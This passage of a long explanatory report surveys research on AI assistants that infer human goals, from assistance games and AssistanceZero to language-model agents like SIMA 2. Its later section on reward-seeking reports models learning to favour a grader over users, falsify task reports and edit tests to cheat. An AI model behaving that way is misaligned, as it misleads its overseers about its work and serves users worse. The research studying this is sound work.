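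An agent may not plan with a model even if one can be recovered from its choices, as Richens and colleagues point out. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem, although it predicts nothing. The table would have no entry for a new kind of goal, even if a separate program could work out the answer from the information in it. To show that an agent uses a model, researchers would have to examine its internal workings or test it on goals unlike those it has practised.

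An agent trained on one goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. If all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is n log₂ m bits, just enough to record which action the policy takes in each state. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full model of the same environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

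So an agent can be perfect at one task even if its policy does not contain enough information to plan for another. This supports the premise that skill at earning one reward does not reliably give skill at earning another, but it does not prove that such an agent has no model. The calculation covers only the agent's choices, and its network may store information that cannot be inferred from them.

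A human partner also violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The state of the world does not show what the partner wants, and the partner's behaviour changes as they learn or change their mind. Even an exact model of the physical world is not enough to handle this, as Carroll and colleagues found with their kitchen planner. The planning assistant AssistanceZero, described in the next section, therefore has to predict what the person will do as well as the effects of its own actions.

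## Helping with a goal the assistant cannot see

The methods in the last three sections need someone to specify a goal or a reward, but a toddler who opens a cabinet for a man with his arms full is given neither. An assistant that helps this way has to work out the goal while it acts, and often has to act before it is sure.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the human knows the reward function. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. In each round, both players see the state and choose an action, and together they try to maximise

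J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

Here a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and the sum runs over all rounds t. The symbol θ stands for what the human wants, such as a destination or the plan of a house. Both players start out knowing how likely each θ is, but only the human sees the actual one.

For the robot, θ is a hidden part of the state. RL researchers call a task whose state is partly hidden a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This POMDP has one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. They also showed that the robot can play optimally without a record of past states and actions if it knows the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible θ.

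Suppose an assistant on the map has to deliver lunch to wherever its partner is going, which is either A or B. Both are at N, and the partner's earlier step from S has raised the probability of B to 0.63. The assistant can leave for B immediately or wait one step to see where the partner goes. If the partner then walks straight to its goal, waiting has a value of 0.9, because the reward comes one step later. If a wrong delivery ends the task, leaving immediately has a value of only 0.63, so the assistant should wait. If it can turn back and still reach A on its third step, leaving immediately has a value of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.81, or 0.93, so it should leave. An assistant that acted only on the more likely goal would leave for B in both cases.

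In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues studied assistants that cannot see a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person is a second decision-maker who has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

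Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees this may conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, bringing the total value to 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, bringing the total to 51. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains over 3 overall. A less efficient demonstration can therefore be more useful, although programs for inverse reinforcement learning are usually designed on the assumption that people demonstrate efficiently.

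### A building game in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. A player builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid where each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The player can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant sees only the world and the player's actions. When either of them places or breaks a block, both gain a point if the change brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point if it takes the building further away.

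An assistant cannot keep a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but it can often help without knowing the whole plan. Once the player has marked the outline of a house, for example, the assistant can dig the foundation.

For training, the researchers replaced the player with a program that imitates human players. They first trained assistants with PPO, the RL algorithm that had also performed poorly in the tile game. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. The table shows the results when it could not, averaged over 1,000 games with houses not used in training.

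| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Simulated player's building actions | Share of house finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| Best version of PPO | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO fails because it has to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward is noisy because it depends on the player's actions as well as the assistant's, even a sensible guess about where a block belongs sometimes loses a point, and games last up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to leave the blocks alone before it has learned to infer the plan from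 the player's actions.

The best version of PPO was rewarded only for its own actions and got extra training on placing the correct blocks. The researchers warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the player from building so that it can do the work itself. When they also trained the best version to predict the plan as a side task, the share it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, so learning to predict the goal did not by itself make PPO more helpful.

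### Planning with a predicted goal

AssistanceZero uses its predictions to plan. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network takes the history of the game and produces four outputs.

| Output | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which actions look promising for the assistant |
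| Value | The return the two players can expect from here |
| Goal | How likely each kind of block is at each place in the finished house |
| Human action | What the player will do next |

AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move because it knows the rules of the game. In the building game, the reward and the player's next action both depend on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero uses its last two outputs to estimate them.

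The search simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each point in a simulation, it picks the assistant's action with the highest

Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history, N(h) is the number of earlier simulated choices at h, and N(h, a) is how many of those were action a. Q(h, a) is the average return after choosing a, π(a | h) comes from the policy output, and c is a constant. The formula favours actions that have done well so far and promising ones that the search has rarely tried. The program then samples a likely action for the player, works out how the world would change and estimates the reward. When a simulation reaches a new history, the value output estimates the rest of the return, and the program updates the averages for the actions that led there.

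If the network gives a 70% probability that a certain place should contain stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would usually do better to wait until the player's actions made the plan clearer.

After each round of games, training adjusts the policy output towards the actions the search preferred and the value output towards the returns that followed. It adjusts the other two outputs towards the true plan and the player's actual actions. AssistanceZero therefore learns to recognise goals by having its guesses corrected, which is possible because the researchers know the plan of every training house. Search seems to matter mainly during training. When the researchers switched it off after training and used only the policy output, the assistant still built 27.3% of the house. In a separate test, a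 version without memory built nothing useful.

AssistanceZero is an RL method, since it learns by playing and finding actions that earn more reward. Its success is therefore evidence against the claim that RL is unsuited to cooperation in general. But it practises on many different houses, has a separate goal predictor and knows the rules of the building world, so its success does not show that training on a single fixed reward would be enough.

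Sixteen people then played with an assistant trained this way. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average. An experienced human player who could not see the plan got 4.0, and an assistant trained by imitation got 1.7. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

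The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict a simulated player's actions in 10,000 games, then learned to copy a human assistant from nine recorded games. Imitation might have done better with more recordings of good assistance.

### Recognising goals with learned values

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict the plan directly. Another way to recognise a goal is to use action values, as Bayesian inverse planning does. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) gets these values from ordinary Q-learning. The program learns to reach each candidate goal separately, then picks the goal whose values best fit another agent's actions.

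The simplest way to measure the fit is to add up the values of the observed steps. Suppose someone on the map goes from S to N and then to B. These steps add up to 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 with the values for goal A and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 with the values for goal B, so the program picks B. It doesn't need to know where the paths lead or be very good at reaching the goals itself. In the experiments, 500 practice episodes per goal were enough.

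Amado and colleagues tested the method on stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and moving around a grid, with four similar candidate goals in each problem. They compared it with an earlier program that runs a planner for each goal as the actions come in. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a program misses the true goal or returns wrong ones. When the programs were given only a tenth of the actions, the planning program scored between 0.39 and 0.59. The best version of the new method, which compares the observed actions with a policy based on the learned values, scored between 0.80 and 0.90. But in the grid, when the person being watched made a short detour, the planning program did better than all versions of the new method.

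This approach requires learning a new set of values whenever a new goal becomes possible. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, reduced this training by practising only three goals in a small grid. They estimated the values for a new goal by combining the three sets, giving more weight to practised goals that lay in a similar direction. This took an average of 1.56 seconds per new goal, compared with 485 seconds for learning the values from scratch. In an empty grid, average accuracy was 97%, compared with 99% when each goal's values were learned separately. Shamir and colleagues expect the method to fail in worlds where the values change abruptly from place to place.

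A goal-conditioned policy covers every goal in its range, which removes the need to combine anything. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained one with hindsight relabelling in a four-room maze. After about 2 million training updates, it could reach goals anywhere in the maze. Training on a single goal succeeded after about 300,000 updates in one run but had not succeeded after 2 million in another. These results on learning speed are preliminary, and they don't establish how accurately the goal-conditioned policy can recognise someone else's goal.

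These recognition programs only observe a person, who ignores them, and a wrong answer does no harm. An assistant's mistakes can get in the person's way, and the person may change their mind while the assistant is still learning what they want.

### Goals that change during the task

In each Minecraft game, the plan stayed the same from start to finish. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) studies a game where the goal can change partway through. Two agents move around a 32 × 32 grid and pick up blocks of three colours. Each block of the goal colour earns both agents a point, and any other block loses them both a point. The goal colour has about a 2% chance of changing at each step. One agent, the leader, stands in for a person and always knows the goal colour. The other, the follower, has to infer it from what the leader does.

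The researchers trained followers with a version of PPO and varied the reward for the goal colour.

| Reward for the goal colour | Average result of picking up a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Loses a third of a point | To avoid all blocks |
| 2 points | No gain or loss | To pick up the goal colour often, with some mistakes |
| 4 points | Gains two-thirds of a point | To pick up every block |

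A simple hand-written follower did better than all of these. It headed for the nearest block of the colour the leader had last picked up.

The followers' scores varied little as the chance of the goal changing at each step ranged from 0 to 75%, so the changing goal was not the only difficulty. Like PPO in Minecraft, the follower that avoided all blocks stopped acting before it could learn to guess better.

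Introducing the penalty for wrong blocks gradually made learning easier. When both agents could see the goal colour, they earned 48.8 points with a gradual penalty and −0.7 with a constant one. Followers also did better with a hidden goal if they had first practised with a visible one. Risukhin and colleagues tried many variations with only a few training runs each, so any small differences between variations may be due to chance.

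### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant may be able to help without knowing the goal, by making more goals achievable. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens:

E(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

I is mutual information, which here measures how much a person's next few actions reveal about the state they end up in. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

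From N on the map, a person can reach three places in one step, so their empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If something blocks the path to B, they can reach only two, and their empowerment falls to 1 bit. An assistant that clears the path increases their empowerment whether or not they want to go to B.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trapped a person trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks. The table gives results for a person in the centre of the grid with a block on each side. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

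| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked best when the list of goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither made progress.

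In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program that could override their commands but had no information about where they wanted to land. When the copilot's training included a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment, people landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without the bonus. The copilot had learned to keep the craft steady, which made it easier to steer.

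When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and would not let people land. A spacecraft on the ground has fewer options than one in the air, just as a person at B has only one way out and an empowerment of 0. An assistant that maximized only empowerment would keep someone at N even if they wanted to be at B.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a measure called effective empowerment, which depends on what the person tends to do instead of everything they could do. The assistant learns to estimate it using the same kind of comparison as contrastive RL. The paper proves that increasing effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward if, among other conditions, the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the person's choices follow a softmax. Real people's goals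 are not spread evenly, and a guarantee about the average does not ensure that the assistant will help with the goal someone has today. The method did better than earlier ones in grid worlds and also worked in Overcooked, but the people were simulated.

Giving one person more control can also leave others with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so colleagues can't find one. They tested this in simulated grids where an assistant moved boxes to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued other goals. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate depended strongly on what the assistant was trained to maximise, and more capable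 assistants did not always do more harm. An assistance game with one human has the same weakness, because the shared reward protects bystanders only if that human cares about them.

### Telling goals from mistakes

To infer someone's goal from their behaviour, an assistant needs to know how people fall short of their goals. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that this is the hardest part. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. The "easy" problem is to work out from this table roughly what the person wants, and he considers even this far from solved.

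Suppose someone on the map always walks from S to N, on to B, back to N and then to A. They may want to reach A without realising that they can skip B, or they may enjoy stopping at B. Both explanations predict the same route, so watching the person for longer won't show which is right. An assistant that takes them straight to A would save them an unnecessary trip if the first explanation is right, but would make them miss a stop they enjoy if the second is.

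Researchers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the assistant has to know which parts of their behaviour to ignore. Most programs use the softmax or a similarly simple rule to do this. Christiano accepts that such rules work in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

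The Minecraft study's evidence comes from a narrow task. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player. Two were RL agents trained to build the house as well as possible, and the one trained with PPO was roughly equivalent to a softmax. Three learned to imitate people from all or half of 18 recorded games played by five people. The last three combined imitation with a search for actions that earn more reward. The table shows the prediction error (lower is better) of the two RL agents and the imitation models that used all the recordings.

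| Model of the player | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | none | 80% |

The model closest to a softmax was by far the worst at predicting what people do. When the researchers paired each assistant with all eight models, the assistants trained with the two RL agents were the least helpful, and those trained with imitation and search were the most helpful overall. The assistant that participants rated 3.1 came from the second group.

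These results support Christiano's view that the model of human error matters a great deal, because the usual simple rule failed even at building small houses. They also show that 18 recorded games were enough to produce a much better model. Prediction accuracy was a useful guide because the researchers had given each player a plan, so a model could learn how people with a known goal behave, including their mistakes. The same approach could work for other tasks where researchers can assign people goals and record what they do, but it would not work for designing a city, where nobody has the correct plan to begin with.

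An assistant does not have to infer everything by watching, since the person can teach and correct it. This helps only if the assistant stays uncertain enough to learn from a correction, and it also has to interpret the correction. When a player breaks a block at the top of a wall, the player may think the wall is too high, want a gap there, or have hit the wrong block. The assistant still needs a model of how people behave, but it can test its interpretation by acting on it and seeing whether the player objects.

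Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment, so that wrong guesses would do less harm. In their grid, an assistant that had put a block on top of the person's goal could have switched to increasing the person's empowerment. It would then have moved the block away without knowing where the person wanted to go.

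## Agents built on language models

When a Minecraft player broke a block at the top of a wall, the assistant had to guess why. If the two could have talked, the player could have said that the walls were too high. Agents built on language models can follow instructions like this, and they start with much more knowledge of what people want than that assistant did.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of web text. It then trains on better text, including written-out reasoning. Finally, developers train it with RL, now across about a million environments. Lambert estimates that RL on balance takes more computing power than pretraining. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 processors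 for less than four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 for four weeks, during which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

In this kind of RL, the state is the text so far, the action is what the model writes next, and the reward comes from a grader, such as a program that tests the model's code. The instruction is part of the text and serves as the goal input g in a goal-conditioned policy. But g can now be any sentence, and the model has already learned what most sentences mean during pretraining. Someone who wants lunch delivered to A without waking the child at N can ask for that without anyone having to write a reward function for it.

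Two of the four premises of the argument against trial-and-error learning still hold for agents built on language models. People's goals vary and often go unstated, and a good partner has to recognise a goal and be able to pursue it. The premise that training on one reward yields behaviour fit only for that reward matters less, because developers train these agents on so many tasks. The premise that trial and error on a fixed reward teaches an agent neither to recognise a partner's goal nor to adapt to it hardly applies, since these agents may learn much of both from human text. For the same reason, their successes are weak evidence about what RL can teach on its own.

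### SIMA 2

In November 2025, Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games. It sees only the picture on the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the agent as a version of the language model Gemini Flash-Lite with extra training on games.

That training began with imitation of recorded human play, which the team matched with instructions. For some recordings, one person watched the game and gave instructions while another carried them out. Another Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of examples. The team then used RL on tasks, each with a saved game state, an instruction and a program to check the result.

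Users can give SIMA 2 a goal in words, in emojis or as a sketch on the screen. It follows instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its game training was in English. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red one. A CARL agent, by contrast, can only accept the kinds of direction it was trained on.

Pretraining supplied this understanding but not the ability to act on it. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the 10 training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, an earlier agent without a language model at its core. It came close to experienced human players but was still well behind them at combat and gathering resources.

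The team kept several games out of training to test the agent on new ones, and measured its success rate in two of them. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. Gemini's training data probably included a lot about Minecraft, so the Viking survival game ASKA, first released in 2024, was a stricter test. SIMA 2 also did better than SIMA 1 there, and could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus.

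People who had never played these games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team counted only these players' first attempts, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. It concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a human beginner but warned against reading much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

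SIMA 2 then practised ASKA without any further recordings of people. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts and repeated the process. The task-setting model could focus on skills the agent was bad at, much as the XLand program chose tasks to suit its agent's ability.

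SIMA 2 at first reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as picking berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. But Gemini also gave the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. Better evidence comes from a test in which a person told the agent what to do next as it worked through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. The practised agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

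The team also had SIMA 2 practise finding things in artificial city scenes. Afterwards it scored higher on most of the similar tasks tested in natural scenes, where it had not practised. In this case, trial and error on some goals improved performance on others, though the tasks mostly involved getting to a place.

### Exploring an island without a task

SIMA 2 always had a task and a score when it practised. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with neither. Researchers at MIT gave an AI coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies of this agent, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there, each on its own island. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but did not tell them to do anything in particular.

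Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's session, keeping only the files it had written. The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes, drew shapes on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments. One agent found that a hard enough impact from the rock produced new cubes, then threw the rock several more times to check.

The researchers then gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 copies that had never been on the island.

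| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 agents built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak without climbing | 3 of 13 agents failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

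Like Tolman and Honzik's rats, the agents had learned about their surroundings before they had any use for the knowledge.

The agents' networks did not change during the experiment, so everything they learned was in their notes. To confirm this, Cloos and colleagues deleted particular facts from the notes and tested the agents again. Without its notes on how to make cubes, an agent built an average of two towers instead of six, but did as well as before on the other tasks. Six agents had found that a block goes much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known. When the notes on this trick were deleted, one of these agents took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the peak.

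Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Another agent never wrote down how to jump onto a platform and never got onto one, even during the tests.

The agents showed goal flexibility, meaning they could use what they knew for goals they had not been given while exploring. But this was on the island they already knew, and no RL took place there. The instruction to be curious also encouraged them to explore. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), a French news report, says that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the thinking behind the behaviour.

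### What RL changes outside its own tasks

RL on one set of tasks can make a language model better or worse at others. The SIMA team measured this by giving the agent three standard tests unrelated to games. The table shows how its scores differ from those of the original Gemini model.

| Test | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
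| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

By these figures, the RL stage raised the mathematics score by about 14% and lowered the other two by 4% to 5%. Overall, learning to play games lowered the mathematics score by 15%, which is a noticeable loss, although the team describes the overall losses as minor. The loss might have been larger if the team had not mixed Gemini's ordinary training data with the recordings to limit forgetting.

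RL can also teach habits that spread beyond the conversations used in training. In 2026, OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations about subjects including health, education and law that put traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. The model did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of good behaviour than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing power.

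Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat this with their own data because OpenAI had not released its data. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The model improved in subjects outside the training data and on general alignment tests, and it became more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. But the results were much weaker for two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for these models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

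The developers of Beam found a way to predict some of these changes. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, the model answers the same prompt several times. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. Suppose a behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty, appears in a share p of the answers, and answers with it score g standard deviations higher than answers without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the equation

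dL/dt ≈ 2k g p(1 − p)

Here L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p / (1 − p)), and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The product p(1 − p) is small when a behaviour is rare, because training has few examples of it to reinforce, and a behaviour that never appears cannot spread. If g stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of answers as one that starts in 10%.

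Beam's developers estimated k from a single run. They found that the starting rate alone was a useful guide, but behaviours could become much more or less common during RL. Including the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate. The equation may also explain why the same training worked on one of Samyani and Jozdien's models and did little for the others. The models may have started with different rates of the behaviours, and the grader may have given more similar scores to the other models' good and bad answers.

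### Learning to please the grader

The million environments in a large RL run have very different tasks, but they all have a grader. A model could therefore learn to work out what each grader rewards and provide it, even though its developers did not intend this. Researchers call this general skill reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is harder to prevent than the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where moving the coin during training was enough to separate "get the coin" from "go right". More varied tasks separate "do what the developers want" from "do what the grader rewards" only if the two goals call for different actions in some of those tasks, and there the reward reinforces the second goal.

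Højmark and colleagues, whose experiment with broken promises appeared at the start of this report, needed a way to tell these two motives apart. Simply teaching a model what its grader prefers did not work. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read invented documents saying that EU law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted the style. So the researchers always set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted a style and users wanted the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

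gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂

The gap is logit R₁ − logit R₂, where R₁ is the rate when the grader wants the style, R₂ is the rate when users want it, and logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'. In the experiment with promises, where the choice was between finishing a task and staying honest, the gap was about 4.2 for the late version of o3 (rates of 87% and 9%) and about 0.7 for the early version (40% and 24%).

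The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. They then applied it to four versions of o3 from different points in its RL run, making 36 copies of each. The copies covered every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, for three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

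The later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three, averaged over 14 tests. The gaps changed much less when the grader was not involved, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear in the short programming tasks and the promise test, and smaller and less certain in two others. The late version was also much more willing than the early one to falsify a report if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

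A further experiment used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned through RL to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests that checked their work. On one style choice, the tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues' documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one way of cheating.

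The o3 results come from one RL run without safety training and mostly from short programming tasks. Released models go through more training and might behave differently. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that the researchers did not notice.

**Why varied training may favour reward-seeking.** Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind can earn reward in 1% of the training, while reward-seeking, such as looking for clues about the grader, might help in all of it. If the model trains on 1,000 kinds for the same total time, each special trick gets a tenth as much practice, but reward-seeking gets as much as before.

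*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate means the variety must be multiplied by about the same factor for reward-seeking to take over. Because the model is so simple, this is only a hypothesis about real training.

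In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures in RL that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can trace an unwanted trait to its cause and change the training. They tested it on several RL set-ups and models.

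Training on varied goals was the main remedy for narrow skills in XLand and for misplaced goals in CoinRun, and it is probably still a good one for both. But an agent that can handle many kinds of task may still do all of them to satisfy the grader, which matters when it works for someone else.

### Working with a user

A model that seeks reward serves users well as long as the grader's criteria match what they want. Højmark and colleagues tested cases where the two conflict. On one coding style, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat favored the grader over users by 83 percentage points, compared with 29 for the original. Even the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's preference for the grader and partly to weak training.

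In ordinary use, the interests of grader and user often coincide, and people can get a great deal of help from the model. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet and its own ideas. The team with Claude got more done and worked faster. The experiment compared working with Claude to working without it, so it does not show how Claude would compare with a human expert.

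The members of that team could explain what they wanted and try again when something went wrong. An agent that follows instructions can also change course without retraining, because a new instruction replaces the old one. SIMA 2's tests include chains of tasks in which the next instruction arrives once the agent has finished the last. They also check that the agent stops when a task is complete, so that it is ready for the next. It is harder for the agent when a user changes their mind halfway through a task, because it has to drop what it is doing and decide which earlier requests still hold. SIMA 2 might struggle with this because it keeps only a short record of what has happened.

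Agents that receive instructions still need goal recognition. An assistant told to "take this to my meeting" can't do so unless it knows where the meeting is. *SIMA 2* reports that its agent can ask a question when a request is ambiguous, which the assistants in Minecraft could not do. But the paper's measurements cover tasks with a stated instruction, and it doesn't report how often the agent asks when it should or when it doesn't need to.

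Whether RL encourages such questions depends on what the grader scores. In the earlier lunch delivery from N, a wrong delivery ends the task. This time, the assistant can spend one step asking for the destination. Asking is worth 0.9, and leaving for B at once is worth 0.63.

| Grader scores | Leave for B at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply only | 0.63 | 0 |
| The whole conversation | 0.63 | 0.9 |

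If a grader checks only whether the first reply completes the delivery, the assistant gets no reward for asking a question, so training makes questions rarer. Scoring the whole conversation instead makes them more common, but only where they are worth the delay. An assistant already 95% sure that B is the right destination would do better to go there without asking. Some researchers have proposed training language models through assistance games, which also reward the whole interaction.

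Beam's equation suggests two further conditions. The model has to ask questions at least occasionally before RL begins, or there will be nothing to reinforce. Pretraining helps because human text is full of people asking each other what they mean. Asking must also lead to higher scores, so some of the training requests have to be ambiguous.

Training on whole conversations also requires someone to answer the agent's questions. Running millions of attempts with real users would be slow and expensive, so a developer may use another language model to play the user. The agent then risks learning habits that suit this simulated user, as the Overcooked agents did with their training partners. If the simulated user always stated its goal clearly when asked, training would not prepare the agent for people like Newton's tappers, who thought they had already made themselves understood.
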